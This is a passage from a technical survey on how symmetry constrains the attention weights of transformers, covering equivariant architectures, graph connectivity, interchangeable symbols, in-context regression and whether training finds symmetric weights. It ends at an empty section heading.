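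*EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) is the latest version. Its normalisation follows the rules above, subtracting means and adding biases only for scalars and using one gain per channel and degree. The original Equiformer normalised each degree separately, which erased the degrees' relative sizes. EquiformerV2 used one normalisation for scalars and another for all higher degrees together. EquiformerV3 divides all degrees by one common number. All three versions are equivariant, so the choice between them can't be based on symmetry. On a dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, replacing EquiformerV2's normalisation with EquiformerV3's reduced the error in predicted forces from 19.73 to 19.28 meV/Å.

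Attention in EquiformerV3 covers only atoms within a certain distance. With an ordinary softmax, an atom crossing this boundary would abruptly change the denominator and hence all the weights. Liao and colleagues therefore multiply each exponential by a function that falls smoothly to zero at the boundary. This function depends only on distance, so the weights remain invariant.

EquiformerV3 also changes the nonlinearity. EquiformerV2 treats the features of a channel as a function on a sphere, evaluates it on a grid of points, applies an ordinary activation at each point and converts the result back. This would be exactly equivariant with infinitely many points, but the activation creates fine detail that a finite grid misses. EquiformerV3 multiplies two such functions and gates the product with a scalar. For features up to degree 6, the product has degree at most 12. Converting it back multiplies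 it by functions of degree up to 6, so a finite grid only has to handle degrees up to 18. The equivariance error of the new operation falls from 0.021 on an 18 × 18 grid to about 10⁻⁶ on a 20 × 20 grid, where the old activation still has an error of 0.00036.

The product also makes the network better at telling atomic neighbourhoods apart. Liao and colleagues tested models with a single attention layer on three pairs of neighbourhoods, such as two with the same distances between atoms but different angles. With gates or the old activation, the models performed at chance on all three pairs, even with three feed-forward layers. With the new operation, one feed-forward layer was enough for the easiest pair and two for all three.

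On a large dataset of crystals, raising the maximum degree from 4 to 6 reduced the force error somewhat, from 43.5 to 41.6 meV/Å. It also increased the number of parameters from 30 million to 49 million and training time from 4,782 to 9,197 GPU-hours, so the gain may not come from angular detail alone.

The *Clebsch-Gordan Transformer* (Howell, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax over invariant scores with a product that combines queries and keys directly into new equivariant features. This product uses the standard coefficients for multiplying representations of different degrees. For two vectors, the vector part of the product is their cross product. The network extracts invariants from the new features, uses them as gates, and multiplies the gated features by the values. The theorem on QK and OV matrices does not apply to this layer.

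Howell and colleagues chose this form for speed. It sums the products of query j and key i − j over all j. A fast Fourier transform can compute this in about N log N steps for N tokens, whereas ordinary attention takes N². But i − j depends on how the tokens are numbered, so the operation is not permutation equivariant, as softmax attention is for any weights. Howell and colleagues restore this equivariance by using the frequencies of a graph instead of positions in a list, or encourage it by training on reordered data.

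## Relabelling graph nodes or vocabulary items: permutations that do restrict the weights

Reordering the tokens restricts neither M nor R, because the permutation acts only on the left of X. Some relabellings permute the coordinates inside every token, and these do restrict the weights. For example, if each token describes a node of a graph, its coordinate j may record whether there is an edge to node j. Renumbering the nodes then reorders both the tokens and their coordinates. Renaming the variables in a formula leaves the tokens in place but changes the symbols they hold. Permutation matrices are orthogonal, so the theorem for several heads covers both cases. Permutation equivariance leaves the weights slightly more freedom than orthogonal equivariance does.

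### One number for a row and a coordinate

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to decide which nodes of a graph are connected by a path. Let N be the adjacency matrix of a graph with n nodes, where N_ij = 1 if i and j are neighbours or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Token i is row i of the n × 2n matrix X = [I, N], so it holds a label for node i followed by a list of its neighbours. The network returns an n × n table whose entries should be positive for connected pairs and zero for all others.

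If a permutation P renumbers the nodes, N becomes PNPᵀ, and the input becomes

[I, PNPᵀ] = P X (I_2 ⊗ Pᵀ).

The P on the left reorders the tokens. The factor on the right permutes the coordinates within each block of n.

Most of the theory concerns a simplified network, the Disentangled Transformer, which has one head per layer and no softmax. Each layer computes (1/n) ReLU(XMXᵀ)X and appends the result to the tokens as new coordinates instead of adding it to the existing ones, so the token width doubles with every layer. The network's output is the sum of all the n × n blocks after the last layer.

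For a layer whose tokens consist of K blocks, equivariance requires M to commute with I_K ⊗ P for every P. If we cut M into n × n blocks, each block must commute with every P. By the argument that gave the Deep Sets layer its two coefficients, each block is then aI + bJ, where J is the n × n matrix of ones. The coefficients here apply to coordinates instead of tokens. For the whole matrix,

M = A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J,

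where A and B are any K × K matrices. With 20 nodes, the first layer's M has 40 × 40 = 1,600 entries, but A and B have only four each, or 8 in total. In the second layer, the number of free entries falls from 6,400 to 32.

Ye and colleagues prove this for layers whose weights are all non-negative. The ReLU then has no effect on non-negative inputs, so the layer is the polynomial XMXᵀX/n. Let Δ be the difference between M and its relabelled version. Equivariance requires XΔXᵀX = 0 for every non-negative X. Choose an X whose only non-zero entries are a 1 in column p of one row and a 1 in column q of another. The product then contains Δ_pp, Δ_pq, Δ_qp and Δ_qq as separate entries, so all four are zero. This holds for any p and q, so Δ = 0. The argument fails without the assumption on signs. If every entry of M is negative, the ReLU sets all the scores to zero on these inputs, and the layer is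 equivariant whatever those entries are.

The theorem also requires each layer to be equivariant on all non-negative inputs of the right size, including many that no graph produces. Ye and colleagues relax this requirement for networks that reach the best possible performance. If such a network is equivariant from input to output, then M + Mᵀ has the form A ⊗ I in every layer, possibly after changes to M that don't affect the answers.

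Softmax attention needs no assumption about signs. Ông and Bökman's theorem implies, though neither paper says so, that every live head cluster has the form A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J if there are at least five nodes and fewer heads than nodes. With so few heads, S_n could exchange clusters only if odd permutations swapped them in pairs while even permutations left them in place. But a block that commutes with all even permutations already has the form aI + bJ, so odd permutations leave it in place too. The rank of A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J is at least n − 1 times the rank of A, so a head with fewer than n − 1 dimensions must have A = 0.

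### Counting walks and counting edges

The matrices A and B do different jobs. In the first layer, A gives nodes i and j the score in position (i, j) of

A_11 I + (A_12 + A_21) N + A_22 N².

The entry (N²)_ij counts the two-step walks from i to j, so it is zero if the nodes are more than two steps apart. The layer then multiplies the scores by X, which adds a third step and produces N³. The next layer combines three copies of N³ into N⁹. With M = I in every layer, a network with L layers therefore computes N to the power 3^L. This gives a perfect answer for every graph whose diameter, the longest distance between two connected nodes, is at most 3^L.

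The matrix B adds the score

B_11 + B_12 d_j + B_21 d_i + B_22 d_i d_j,

where d_i is the degree of node i, here the number of ones in row i of N. This score depends on how many neighbours each node has but not on who they are. If any entry of B is positive, unconnected nodes get positive scores too, and with non-negative weights no later layer can cancel them. A perfect network of this kind therefore has B = 0 in its first layer.

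The limit of 3^L is exact for non-negative weights. Ye and colleagues prove that if n is at least (7/3)·3^L + 2, every such network fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. The proof has two cases. If some layer ever gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes, a small number of nodes is enough to cause the error, and the remaining nodes can form a chain of length 3^L + 1. If no layer ever makes this error, information travels at most 3^L steps, and the network misses the connection between the ends of the chain.

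Trained networks had the same limit even though their weights could be negative. A two-layer Disentangled Transformer trained on graphs of 24 nodes was at least 99% accurate for pairs up to nine steps apart, but not for more distant ones. With three layers and 64 nodes, the limit was 27 steps. An ordinary two-layer transformer also reached nine steps.

### How the training graphs decide between A and B

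Training may not find a solution even when the transformer is able to represent one. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. They counted a graph as correct only if the network's output was right for every pair of nodes. The network scored almost perfectly on new graphs of the same kind, but nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every node is linked to every other). No distance in these test graphs exceeds nine, so the task is within the two-layer limit. Adding layers and searching over training settings did not help.

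Degrees are a useful shortcut for predicting whether two nodes are connected in sparse random graphs, because two nodes with many edges probably both belong to the one large component. They don't help on the test graphs. In the two cliques, the product d_i d_j is 100 for every pair, connected or not. In the two chains, it is 9 for two inner nodes of different chains but only 4 for the two ends of the same chain.

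Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer Disentangled Transformer on 4,096 graphs with eight nodes. They started from random weights and imposed no symmetry, yet M converged approximately to the form A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J. The same happened in networks with two and three layers. A later section covers symmetry that emerges in other tasks.

Both parts of M grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, after which the A part kept growing and the B part shrank. The gradients explain this. At first, the network assigns low scores to most connected pairs, so any increase in the scores reduces the loss. Once the network gets the easy pairs right, B mainly gives positive scores to unconnected pairs, which the loss penalises. But if a graph is connected and its diameter exceeds 3^L, it contains pairs that the A part cannot reach, and only B can reduce the loss on them. Ye and colleagues prove that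 training removes B if the penalty outweighs this benefit on average. The proof assumes that the weights are non-negative and already have the symmetric form. Its condition depends on the trained weights as well as the graphs, so the data alone are not enough to check it.

The analysis suggests removing training graphs that are too hard for the network. For one layer, the limit is a diameter of 3. Training only on graphs within this limit raised the A part's share of M (measured by squared size) to nearly 100%. Allowing a diameter of 4 made the network rely on degrees again. With a maximum diameter of 2, the network handled short chains but failed on longer ones, so the training data also need graphs at the limit. A few harder graphs did no harm as long as the A part's share stayed above roughly 90%. The remedy also worked for the ordinary two-layer transformer, which generalised to both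 chains and cliques after training on graphs with a diameter of at most 9.

Orthogonal equivariance would remove the degree shortcut without changing the data. This is an inference from the previous section, not a result of Ye and colleagues. If a layer has to be equivariant when any orthogonal n × n matrix Q acts on each block of coordinates, then B must be zero, because QJQᵀ = (Q1)(Q1)ᵀ equals J only if Q sends the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. This leaves M = A ⊗ I, the same form as for tokens that contain several vectors. The walk-counting solution still works because (QNQᵀ)ᵏ = QNᵏQᵀ. Graph connectivity does not have this larger symmetry, since QNQᵀ is usually not the adjacency matrix of any graph. Without B, a Disentangled Transformer would treat all pairs beyond its limit as unconnected.

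### What a head can do with interchangeable symbols

Renaming the variables in a logical formula usually leaves its meaning unchanged, and two formulas that differ only in this way are called alpha-equivalent. If each symbol has its own axis in the embedding space, renaming replaces X by XPᵀ. When all the symbols are interchangeable, a single head with a nonzero OV matrix must have M = aI + bJ. Since xᵀJy = 1 for every pair of tokens, the bJ term adds the same constant to all the scores, and softmax cancels it. The head can therefore only test whether two tokens hold the same symbol.

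Real formulas also contain symbols with fixed meanings, such as "and" and "not". With f fixed symbols, M has f² free parameters for pairs of fixed symbols, 2f for pairs of a fixed and an interchangeable symbol, plus a and b. For ten fixed symbols and 100 variables, 122 free parameters determine all 12,100 entries. This number does not depend on the number of variables, so a model with this symmetry can process more variables than appeared in its training data. An ordinary model learns a separate vector for each symbol, so it has no useful vector for a symbol that was absent from training.

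Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* using templates, which are strings with placeholders. In their simplest task, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. The model trains on strings such as AA and AB, and the test uses strings of new symbols, such as CC and CD. Another task uses short programs that set two variables to 1 and −1 and print one of them, and the test programs have new variable names.

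Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks fail on the new symbols however much data they have. An idealised network that compares a new string with the training strings position by position illustrates why. CC and CD match none of the training strings at any position, so the network cannot distinguish their templates. Attention can use the 2 × 2 matrix XXᵀ, which has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol. This matrix is all ones for AA and CC and the identity for AB and CD, so it identifies the template whatever the symbols are.

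A theorem in the same paper shows that a very wide one-layer transformer can learn any such task with numerical labels, provided no string fits two templates. The error tends to zero as the number of examples and the variety of symbols grow. The proof covers training only the final layer, with the other weights left random. In experiments, ordinary transformers also succeeded but needed a lot of data for such simple tasks.

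Returning a symbol is harder than returning a number. In the copying task, the network receives one symbol and must return it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, for a single attention layer with a large embedding dimension, the first steps of training do not reduce the error on new symbols. These steps change R mainly along the vectors of the training symbols, and in a high-dimensional space a new symbol's vector is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

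To fix this, they replaced M by M + aI and R by R + bI, with two trainable numbers a and b for each head. The term aI raises the score of tokens that hold the same symbol, and bI copies the attended token whether or not its symbol is new. These are the only terms that orthogonal equivariance allows in a single head. An ordinary head cannot produce them exactly, because aI has full rank and the product of a head's query and key weights does not. The rest of M and R stays free, so the modification makes the symmetric solution easier to find but does not require it.

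On several template tasks, the added terms reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten. They also helped on ordinary text, where the benefit of symbol symmetry is less obvious. Adding 288 parameters to GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, lowered perplexity from 64.00 to 60.46 on the small Wikitext2 dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger Wikitext103. Some heads of the standard pretrained GPT-2 already had strong diagonals, which suggests that training can produce similar terms without them being added.

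### From random names to exact symmetry

Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, changed the embeddings instead of the attention weights. Each interchangeable symbol's embedding consists of a learned vector shared by all such symbols, followed by a random vector that distinguishes it from the others. The random vectors change at every training step, so the network cannot adapt to any one set of them. One can create new symbols at any time by drawing more random vectors.

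They also introduced alpha-covariance, a measure of consistency under renaming. To compute it, one renames the symbols of a problem in many ways, collects the model's answers and translates them back to the original names. If p versions of the problem produce u different answers, the alpha-covariance is 1 − (u − 1)/(p − 1), which is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. For instance, a formula with three variables and five available names has 60 versions, and if these produce two different answers, the alpha-covariance is 0.983.

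Random embeddings encourage this consistency but do not guarantee it. The network had trained on formulas with at most five variables, and in a test with ten, its alpha-covariance was only 21% for propositional logic and 28% for linear temporal logic, which describes how the truth of statements changes over time.

In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) made the symmetry exact. Their network processes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each variable (interchangeable symbol). In the stream for x, every occurrence of x has a special embedding and all other variables share a placeholder. All streams use the same weights. Some attention layers work within each stream. Others let each stream attend to a combined stream, which averages all the streams except at positions that hold a variable, where it uses that variable's own stream. The score for outputting x comes from the stream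 for x, and the scores for fixed symbols are averaged over all the streams.

Renaming the variables only reorders the streams, so the network is equivariant for any weights, as it is when tokens are reordered. The weights are still restricted, however, because all streams must share them. If we place all the streams in one long vector, applying the same matrix to each stream has the form A ⊗ I, and averaging over them has the form B ⊗ J.

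Işık and Li trained networks to find variable values that make a propositional formula true, or a sequence of events that satisfies a temporal formula. In one version of the training data, the variables in every answer first appeared in the same order, which gave ordinary networks a misleading cue. Another version had 80,000 examples instead of 800,000. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the usual test set.

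| Training data | Model | Propositional logic | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary transformer | 95.62 | 98.23 |
| Fixed order of variables | Ordinary transformer | 41.57 | 34.13 |
| Fixed order of variables | Ordinary, variables renamed at random in training | 93.85 | 97.96 |
| Fixed order of variables | Random embeddings | 93.25 | 95.94 |
| Fixed order of variables | Parallel streams | 98.03 | 98.24 |
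| One tenth of the examples | Ordinary transformer | 63.26 | 87.47 |
| One tenth of the examples | Ordinary, variables renamed at random in training | 57.48 | 89.50 |
| One tenth of the examples | Random embeddings | 55.23 | 87.32 |
| One tenth of the examples | Parallel streams | 70.43 | 93.46 |

With few propositional examples, only the exact method did better than the ordinary transformer, and both approximate methods did worse. The alpha-covariance of the parallel streams was 100% throughout, as the theorem guarantees. The general-purpose language model GPT-5.2, since superseded, solved 99.73% of the propositional problems even though its alpha-covariance was only 1% for formulas with five variables. Many formulas have several solutions, so a model can give a different answer after each renaming and be right every time.

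After training on formulas with at most five variables, the parallel streams solved 95.05% of the propositional problems on longer formulas with up to ten, compared with the 77.70% that Işık and colleagues reported for random embeddings. They did not improve results on temporal logic, where the scores were 90.47% and 90.76%. Işık and Li attribute this to the operators, because the propositional formulas contain ones such as "exclusive or" that relate variables to each other, whereas the main difficulty of the temporal formulas is reasoning about time. In support of this explanation, removing all attention to the averaged streams lowered the propositional score to 72.35% but the temporal score only to 84.13%.

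Designers can also convert a trained transformer to this form. Işık and Li used one variable's learned vector as the special embedding and another's as the placeholder, then trained the network for one more pass through the data. The converted model, which like the original had no attention to the averaged streams, solved 85.91% of the larger temporal problems. A network of the same design trained from scratch solved 84.13%.

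The compute needed for attention grows in proportion to the number of variables. This is manageable for ten variables but could be too much for a computer program with hundreds. The network also cannot produce a new variable name, because it has streams only for the variables in its input.

### A symbol axis for puzzles

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for puzzles. It starts from recurrent reasoning models, which apply a small transformer block to a puzzle many times, refining the solution each time. Two earlier models of this kind, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, learn a separate vector for each digit or colour.

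The new model, SE-RRM, stores a vector for each pair of position and symbol. In a Sudoku, the vector for a cell and the digit 7 starts as a shared embedding if the cell contains a 7 and as zeros otherwise. Each block applies attention across positions for each symbol, then across symbols at each position. Permuting the digits only reorders the symbol axis, so the digits in the solution are permuted in the same way. Attention across symbols replaces the plain average of the parallel streams with a weighted average whose weights depend on the content.

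All three models trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles of size 9 × 9, with 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved completely.

| Model | Parameters | 9 × 9 | 4 × 4 | 9 × 9 with 128 steps instead of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 63.53 | 0 | 68.15 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 71.94 | 0 | 79.78 |
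| SE-RRM | 2 million | 93.73 | 95.46 | 98.84 |

Another version of the Tiny Recursive Model, which replaces attention with a fully connected layer across positions, had already solved 87.4% of the 9 × 9 puzzles, but it works for only one grid size. SE-RRM can process 16 × 16 and 25 × 25 puzzles, which need symbols the earlier models don't have. It solved none of these larger puzzles, but filled in 52% and 31% of the empty cells correctly, compared with about 6% and 4% for random guessing.

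The advantage was smaller on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured grids in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. SE-RRM scored 45.3% on the first version and 7.1% on the second, compared with 44.6% and 7.8% for the Tiny Recursive Model. These differences are well within the statistical uncertainty. The symmetry did let SE-RRM train on eight altered versions of each puzzle instead of about 1,000. The symmetry is not exact here, because a colour can have a special role in a particular puzzle. The model therefore learns a separate vector for each colour in each type of puzzle, starting from identical values.

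Mazes serve as a control because their symbols, such as walls and starting points, are not interchangeable. Freinschlag and colleagues therefore gave each symbol its own embedding, which removed the symmetry. Their model still solved 88.8% of the mazes, compared with 85.3% for the Tiny Recursive Model. They suggest that the larger input representation or the extra attention layer may explain the improvement. Either could also explain part of the improvement on 9 × 9 Sudoku, but the ability to accept new digits comes from the shared embedding.

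## Whether training finds these weights without being forced

Ordinary training sometimes finds symmetric weights even when the designer doesn't impose them. In the graph-connectivity task, for instance, the QK matrix of an unconstrained network converged to roughly the form A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J. Symmetric data lead to symmetric weights only under certain conditions, and trained networks often end up symmetric in a weaker sense than the theorems require.

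### From symmetric data to symmetric weights

Suppose that rotating every input and its target by Q doesn't change the distribution of the data, and that the loss stays the same when prediction and target rotate together. Given the rotated tokens, the weights QMQᵀ and QRQᵀ produce the rotated output of M and R, so both sets of weights have the same average loss. If M and R minimise that loss, so do QMQᵀ and QRQᵀ.

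If only one function minimises the loss, both sets of weights must compute it, so that function is equivariant. The theorem for several heads then gives the possible QK and OV matrices. But if many functions minimise the loss, a rotation may just turn one into another.

Two rotation-invariant losses for a vector w in the plane show the difference. The loss ‖w‖² has a single minimiser, w = 0, which every rotation leaves in place. The loss (‖w‖² − 1)² is minimised by every vector of length 1, and no rotation except the identity leaves any of these vectors in place. Training ends at one of them, so the result is less symmetric than the loss.

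With squared error, the best prediction for an input is the average of its possible targets. This average has the symmetry of the task and is unique for inputs that occur in the data, so a flexible network with enough data should approach an equivariant function on those inputs. However, a network too small to compute the average may have several equally good approximations. A finite training set is also rarely symmetric, although data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training examples, makes it more symmetric.

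### Regression inside a prompt

The minimiser is unique for in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains n examples (x_i, y_i) and a new input x, and the network must predict the y for x. The examples satisfy y_i = wᵀx_i plus noise, where w is a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt, so the network must infer the relation from the examples while its weights stay fixed. Each example is a token consisting of the d-dimensional vector x_i followed by the number y_i. The last token contains x followed by a zero in place of the unknown y.

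Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, analysed a single attention head without softmax on this task. They drew x_i and w from normal distributions that look the same in every direction, so rotating the inputs doesn't change how likely a prompt is. They proved that every minimiser of the loss makes the prediction

ŷ = η Σ_i y_i x_iᵀx

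for one particular number η. This is also the prediction of a linear model that starts at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the examples, with step size η. One head that computes it has a QK matrix equal to the identity on the coordinates of x and zero elsewhere, and an OV matrix that passes on only y_i. This is the form derived earlier for tokens that hold one vector and one scalar.

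The proof of uniqueness starts from the ridge regression solution ŵ, which is the ideal estimate of w. The loss is a constant plus the expected squared distance between ŵ and the weight vector that the head effectively applies to x. The head cannot compute ŵ, which requires inverting a matrix, so Mahankali and colleagues replace ŵ with ηXᵀy, where the rows of X are the x_i and y lists the y_i. They show that this changes the loss only by a constant. The proof uses the averages of XᵀyyᵀX and Xᵀyŵᵀ over all prompts. Both averages commute with every rotation, so both are multiples of the identity, and the ratio of the two multiples gives η. The head can match ηXᵀy exactly, so any head that minimises the loss must do so.

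The theorem determines the prediction but not every weight. For example, doubling M and halving R in a head without softmax doesn't change the prediction. Mahankali and colleagues note that two other groups posted similar results earlier. One of these groups also proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches the minimum.

Changing the input distribution changes the weights. If x_i has covariance matrix Σ and w has covariance Σ⁻¹, the optimal prediction becomes η Σ_i y_i x_iᵀΣ⁻¹x. If the variances along two axes are 4 and 1, for example, the relevant block of M is a multiple of diag(¼, 1) instead of the identity. The data still have a symmetry group, but it preserves xᵀΣ⁻¹x instead of xᵀx. The relation between x and y, however, need not be linear for the original formula to be optimal. Mahankali and colleagues prove that the formula remains optimal, possibly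 with a different η, when a random neural network generates y, provided the distribution of such networks is symmetric under rotation and change of sign.

These theorems describe the minimum of the loss for a head without softmax. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained softmax heads from random weights, using 40 examples per prompt and inputs of dimension 5. The heads had the same dimension as the tokens, so the rank limit that forces M = 0 in smaller heads did not apply. In every head, the QK block for the inputs became close to a multiple of the identity, aI, and the OV matrix passed on only y_i, scaled by a number b. This pattern appeared early and persisted through 500,000 training steps.

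A single head had a ≈ 0.52 and b ≈ 1.42. With two heads, one had a ≈ 0.13 and b ≈ 3.5, and the other had the same values with negative signs. When a is small, the softmax weight of example j is approximately (1 + a(s_j − s̄))/n, where s_j = x_jᵀx and s̄ is the average of these scores. The constant parts of the two heads cancel, leaving

ŷ ≈ (2ab/n) Σ_j y_j(s_j − s̄).

Two softmax heads therefore closely approximate the optimal head without softmax, except that they also subtract the average input. In the trained network, 2ab was 0.887, close to the optimum of 0.879 from the theory of He and colleagues.

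A four-head network learned the same predictor with different weights. It had one positive head, two negative heads that together acted as one, and a fourth head that contributed almost nothing. When He and colleagues used inputs with unequal variances, the QK matrices took on the covariance structure of the data instead of the identity, as the theory for heads without softmax would suggest.

### Point clouds and approximate symmetry

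In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points, a setting with no such formula for the optimum. The networks had two blocks with one attention head each, tokens of width 64 and no position information. Each shape appeared in training with a limited number of randomly transformed copies, and the loss measured only classification error.

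They ranked symmetries by how many copies the network needed to learn them, which is not the same as the order in which it learned them during a training run. From easiest to hardest, the groups were:

1. translations, rotations (with or without reflections) and changes of scale, each on its own,
2. combinations of these, such as rotation with translation, and
3. transformations that distort angles, such as shearing.

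One of their datasets had five classes of shape: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. Stretching and shearing do not change which class a shape belongs to, yet the network still struggled with the third group. That group's last place therefore cannot be explained by the transformations changing the correct answer.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that combining rotation and translation is difficult because a fixed number of copies covers the combined group more thinly, since it has six dimensions instead of three. The small errors left over from each symmetry may also add up. Suitable functions do exist, because any function that is exactly invariant to both rotation and translation is also invariant to the two together.

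After training on rotations of less than 90 degrees, the networks remained fairly accurate on rotations between 90 and 180 degrees. Their accuracy was only slightly below that of PointNet, a network with dedicated modules for aligning its input, and well above that of Deep Sets. All three kinds of network had more difficulty extrapolating to larger translations.

The transformer learned to handle translations by representing points relative to a landmark, since these relative positions do not change when the whole shape moves. In the first block, the points of a shape tended to attend to the same landmark point. The attention output pointed in roughly the opposite direction to the tokens, so adding it through the residual connection amounted to subtracting the landmark. Removing the residual connections from a simplified attention-only network stopped it from being both accurate and translation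 invariant.

For rotations, the relevant finding is that attention weights barely changed when Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated shapes the network had not seen. This might suggest that M commutes with rotations, but a lemma in their paper shows that a weaker condition is enough. Rotating the tokens by Q replaces M by QᵀMQ in every score. As noted earlier, softmax cancels any constant added to all the scores in a row, and taking logarithms shows that there is no other way for two rows of scores to give the same weights. The attention weights are therefore unchanged exactly when

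x_iᵀ(QᵀMQ − M)(x_j − x_k) = 0 for all tokens i, j and k.

A multiple of the identity meets this condition for every input and every rotation, but a trained network only needs to meet it approximately, and only for the tokens and rotations that occur.

How much freedom this leaves depends on the tokens. If they were the raw points in three dimensions, four points not in one plane would be enough to force QᵀMQ = M. But the network first maps each point to 64 numbers. Only a linear map, a bias and LayerNorm come between the points and the first attention layer, so the tokens that reach it lie in a subspace of at most five dimensions. The QK matrix has 4,096 entries, but at most 25 independent combinations of them can affect the scores, and the data do not constrain the rest. This count is an inference from the architecture; Santos-Escriche and colleagues do not state it.

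Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained networks on an equivariant task, predicting the direction perpendicular to a surface at each of its points. An attention layer is equivariant if its attention weights do not change under rotation and its value vectors rotate with the input. The attention weights were again nearly invariant, but the value matrix was not a multiple of the identity. They conclude that the layer is equivariant only approximately and only on the data.

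The second finding is weaker evidence of asymmetry than it seems, because a token of width 64 can hold many three-dimensional vectors and, as shown earlier, an equivariant matrix can mix them freely. In an unknown basis, such a matrix would look nothing like a multiple of the identity.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues measured the inner products between value vectors, which any orthogonal action preserves, so they did not need to know the basis. These inner products changed little under rotation. This supports approximate equivariance but cannot establish it, because the inner products would also stay the same if the value vectors did not respond to rotation at all. The feed-forward part of the block preserved inner products less well, though still much better than a random baseline.

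### From the whole network to its layers

If a network as a whole has become equivariant, we can ask whether its layers must have done so too. The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, answers yes for identifiable networks. Its proof is another uniqueness argument, about weights that compute the same function instead of weights that have the same loss:

1. Transform the input of an equivariant network by a group element g and undo the transformation on the output. The function stays the same.
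2. Absorb the two transformations into the weights of the first and last layers. This gives new weights that compute the same function.
3. Because the network is identifiable, the new weights differ from the old ones only by a change of coordinates in each hidden layer, such as a renumbering of heads, and this change is unique.
4. Because it is unique, the changes for different members of G compose as the members themselves do. They therefore form a group action on each hidden layer, and every layer is equivariant to it.

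The second step requires that the first and last layers can absorb the group's action. Ordinary linear maps can absorb any linear action that treats all tokens alike, and Shahverdi and colleagues extend the argument to reorderings of the tokens. The argument does not apply to Deep Sets, because its restricted linear layers cannot absorb an arbitrary transformation.

The third step requires the stronger assumption, identifiability. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for fully connected networks with some activation functions, including tanh, but not for deep softmax attention.

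The small tanh networks that Shahverdi and colleagues trained with a penalty on mirrored images, described earlier, fit the theorem well. Most of the 64 first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the opposite sign. Mirroring the image therefore just permutes the neurons and changes some signs. In a tanh classifier, the best linear map between the hidden vectors of images and those of their mirror images had a median relative error of 0.077 for left-right mirroring and 0.48 for up-down mirroring, which the penalty did not cover.

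They also trained a network with eight attention heads to reproduce images. When they mirrored an image, the attention patterns of most heads were mirrored too, and two heads swapped roles. The theorem allows both behaviours but does not explain how training reaches an equivariant function.

### Heads that arrange themselves into orbits

For a single softmax layer, Ông and Bökman's theorem gives a prediction that one can check in each head. They trained an attention layer with 32 unconstrained heads of dimension 8 on addition modulo p, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after p − 1. The task is to map three numbers (a, b, c) to the sums (b + c, c + a, a + b). For p = 24, the input (20, 4, 13) gives (17, 9, 0). Adding 1 to all three inputs adds 2 to all three outputs, so the task is equivariant to a group of p shifts. Each number has its own axis in the embedding space, and a shift permutes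 these axes.

Training used two losses, one for wrong answers and one for violations of equivariance on random vectors. With the first loss alone, the layer learned the task without becoming equivariant. This is an example of the gap described at the start of this section, since the task uses only p of the possible token vectors and doesn't constrain the layer's output on the rest. With the second loss alone, the OV matrices often collapsed towards zero, because a layer that always returns zero is perfectly equivariant. With both losses, the heads developed the following structure.

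| p | Arrangement of the heads | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | an orbit of 12 different QK matrices | 100% |
| 15 | 26 heads in an orbit of 15 clusters, 2 individually symmetric heads, 4 heads in a square | 0% |
| 17 | 22 heads in an approximate orbit of 17 clusters, 2 individually symmetric heads, 8 heads in an octagon | 95% |

For p = 15, one cluster had three heads, nine had two and five had one. The individual OV matrices of these heads did not form an orbit, but the sums within each cluster did, as the theorem requires. The four heads in the square are an exception, because the size of an orbit must divide 15. They accounted for about 0.48% of the total squared size of the weights, so they had little effect on equivariance.

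An orbit for p = 17 must have 1 or 17 members, so the octagon is not an orbit either. Ông and Bökman suggest that eight evenly spaced heads approximate a circle, which every rotation preserves. Training may stop there because it would have to pass through a worse arrangement to reach a better one. The pairs of heads in the larger orbit did not share exactly the same QK matrix, so even that orbit was only approximate.

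The layers for p = 24 and p = 15 both reached 100% accuracy on their training examples, but the p = 15 layer failed on every test example. Equivariance only relates the answers for triples that are shifts of each other, so a layer can be equivariant without having learned to add. Ông and Bökman infer that the heads' structure comes from the pressure towards equivariance and not from solving the task.

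The second experiment used no equivariance loss. A vision transformer received images of arrows depicting a vector field and had to output the vector and its four derivatives for each patch. The symmetry group was D_4, and the training data included rotated and mirrored images. The six heads in the final attention layer learned the mixed arrangement described earlier, with four forming an orbit and the other two each symmetric on its own.

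However, only this last attention layer was unconstrained. The eleven layers before it were equivariant by design, so its input tokens already transformed correctly under a known action. The experiment therefore shows that one layer can learn symmetric weights when the rest of the network supplies the symmetry, which is easier than learning the symmetry from scratch. Ông and Bökman also measured distances between weight matrices in a way that ignores directions in which the tokens never vary, since nothing in training pushes those parts of the weights to be symmetric.

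### The symmetry of the training algorithm

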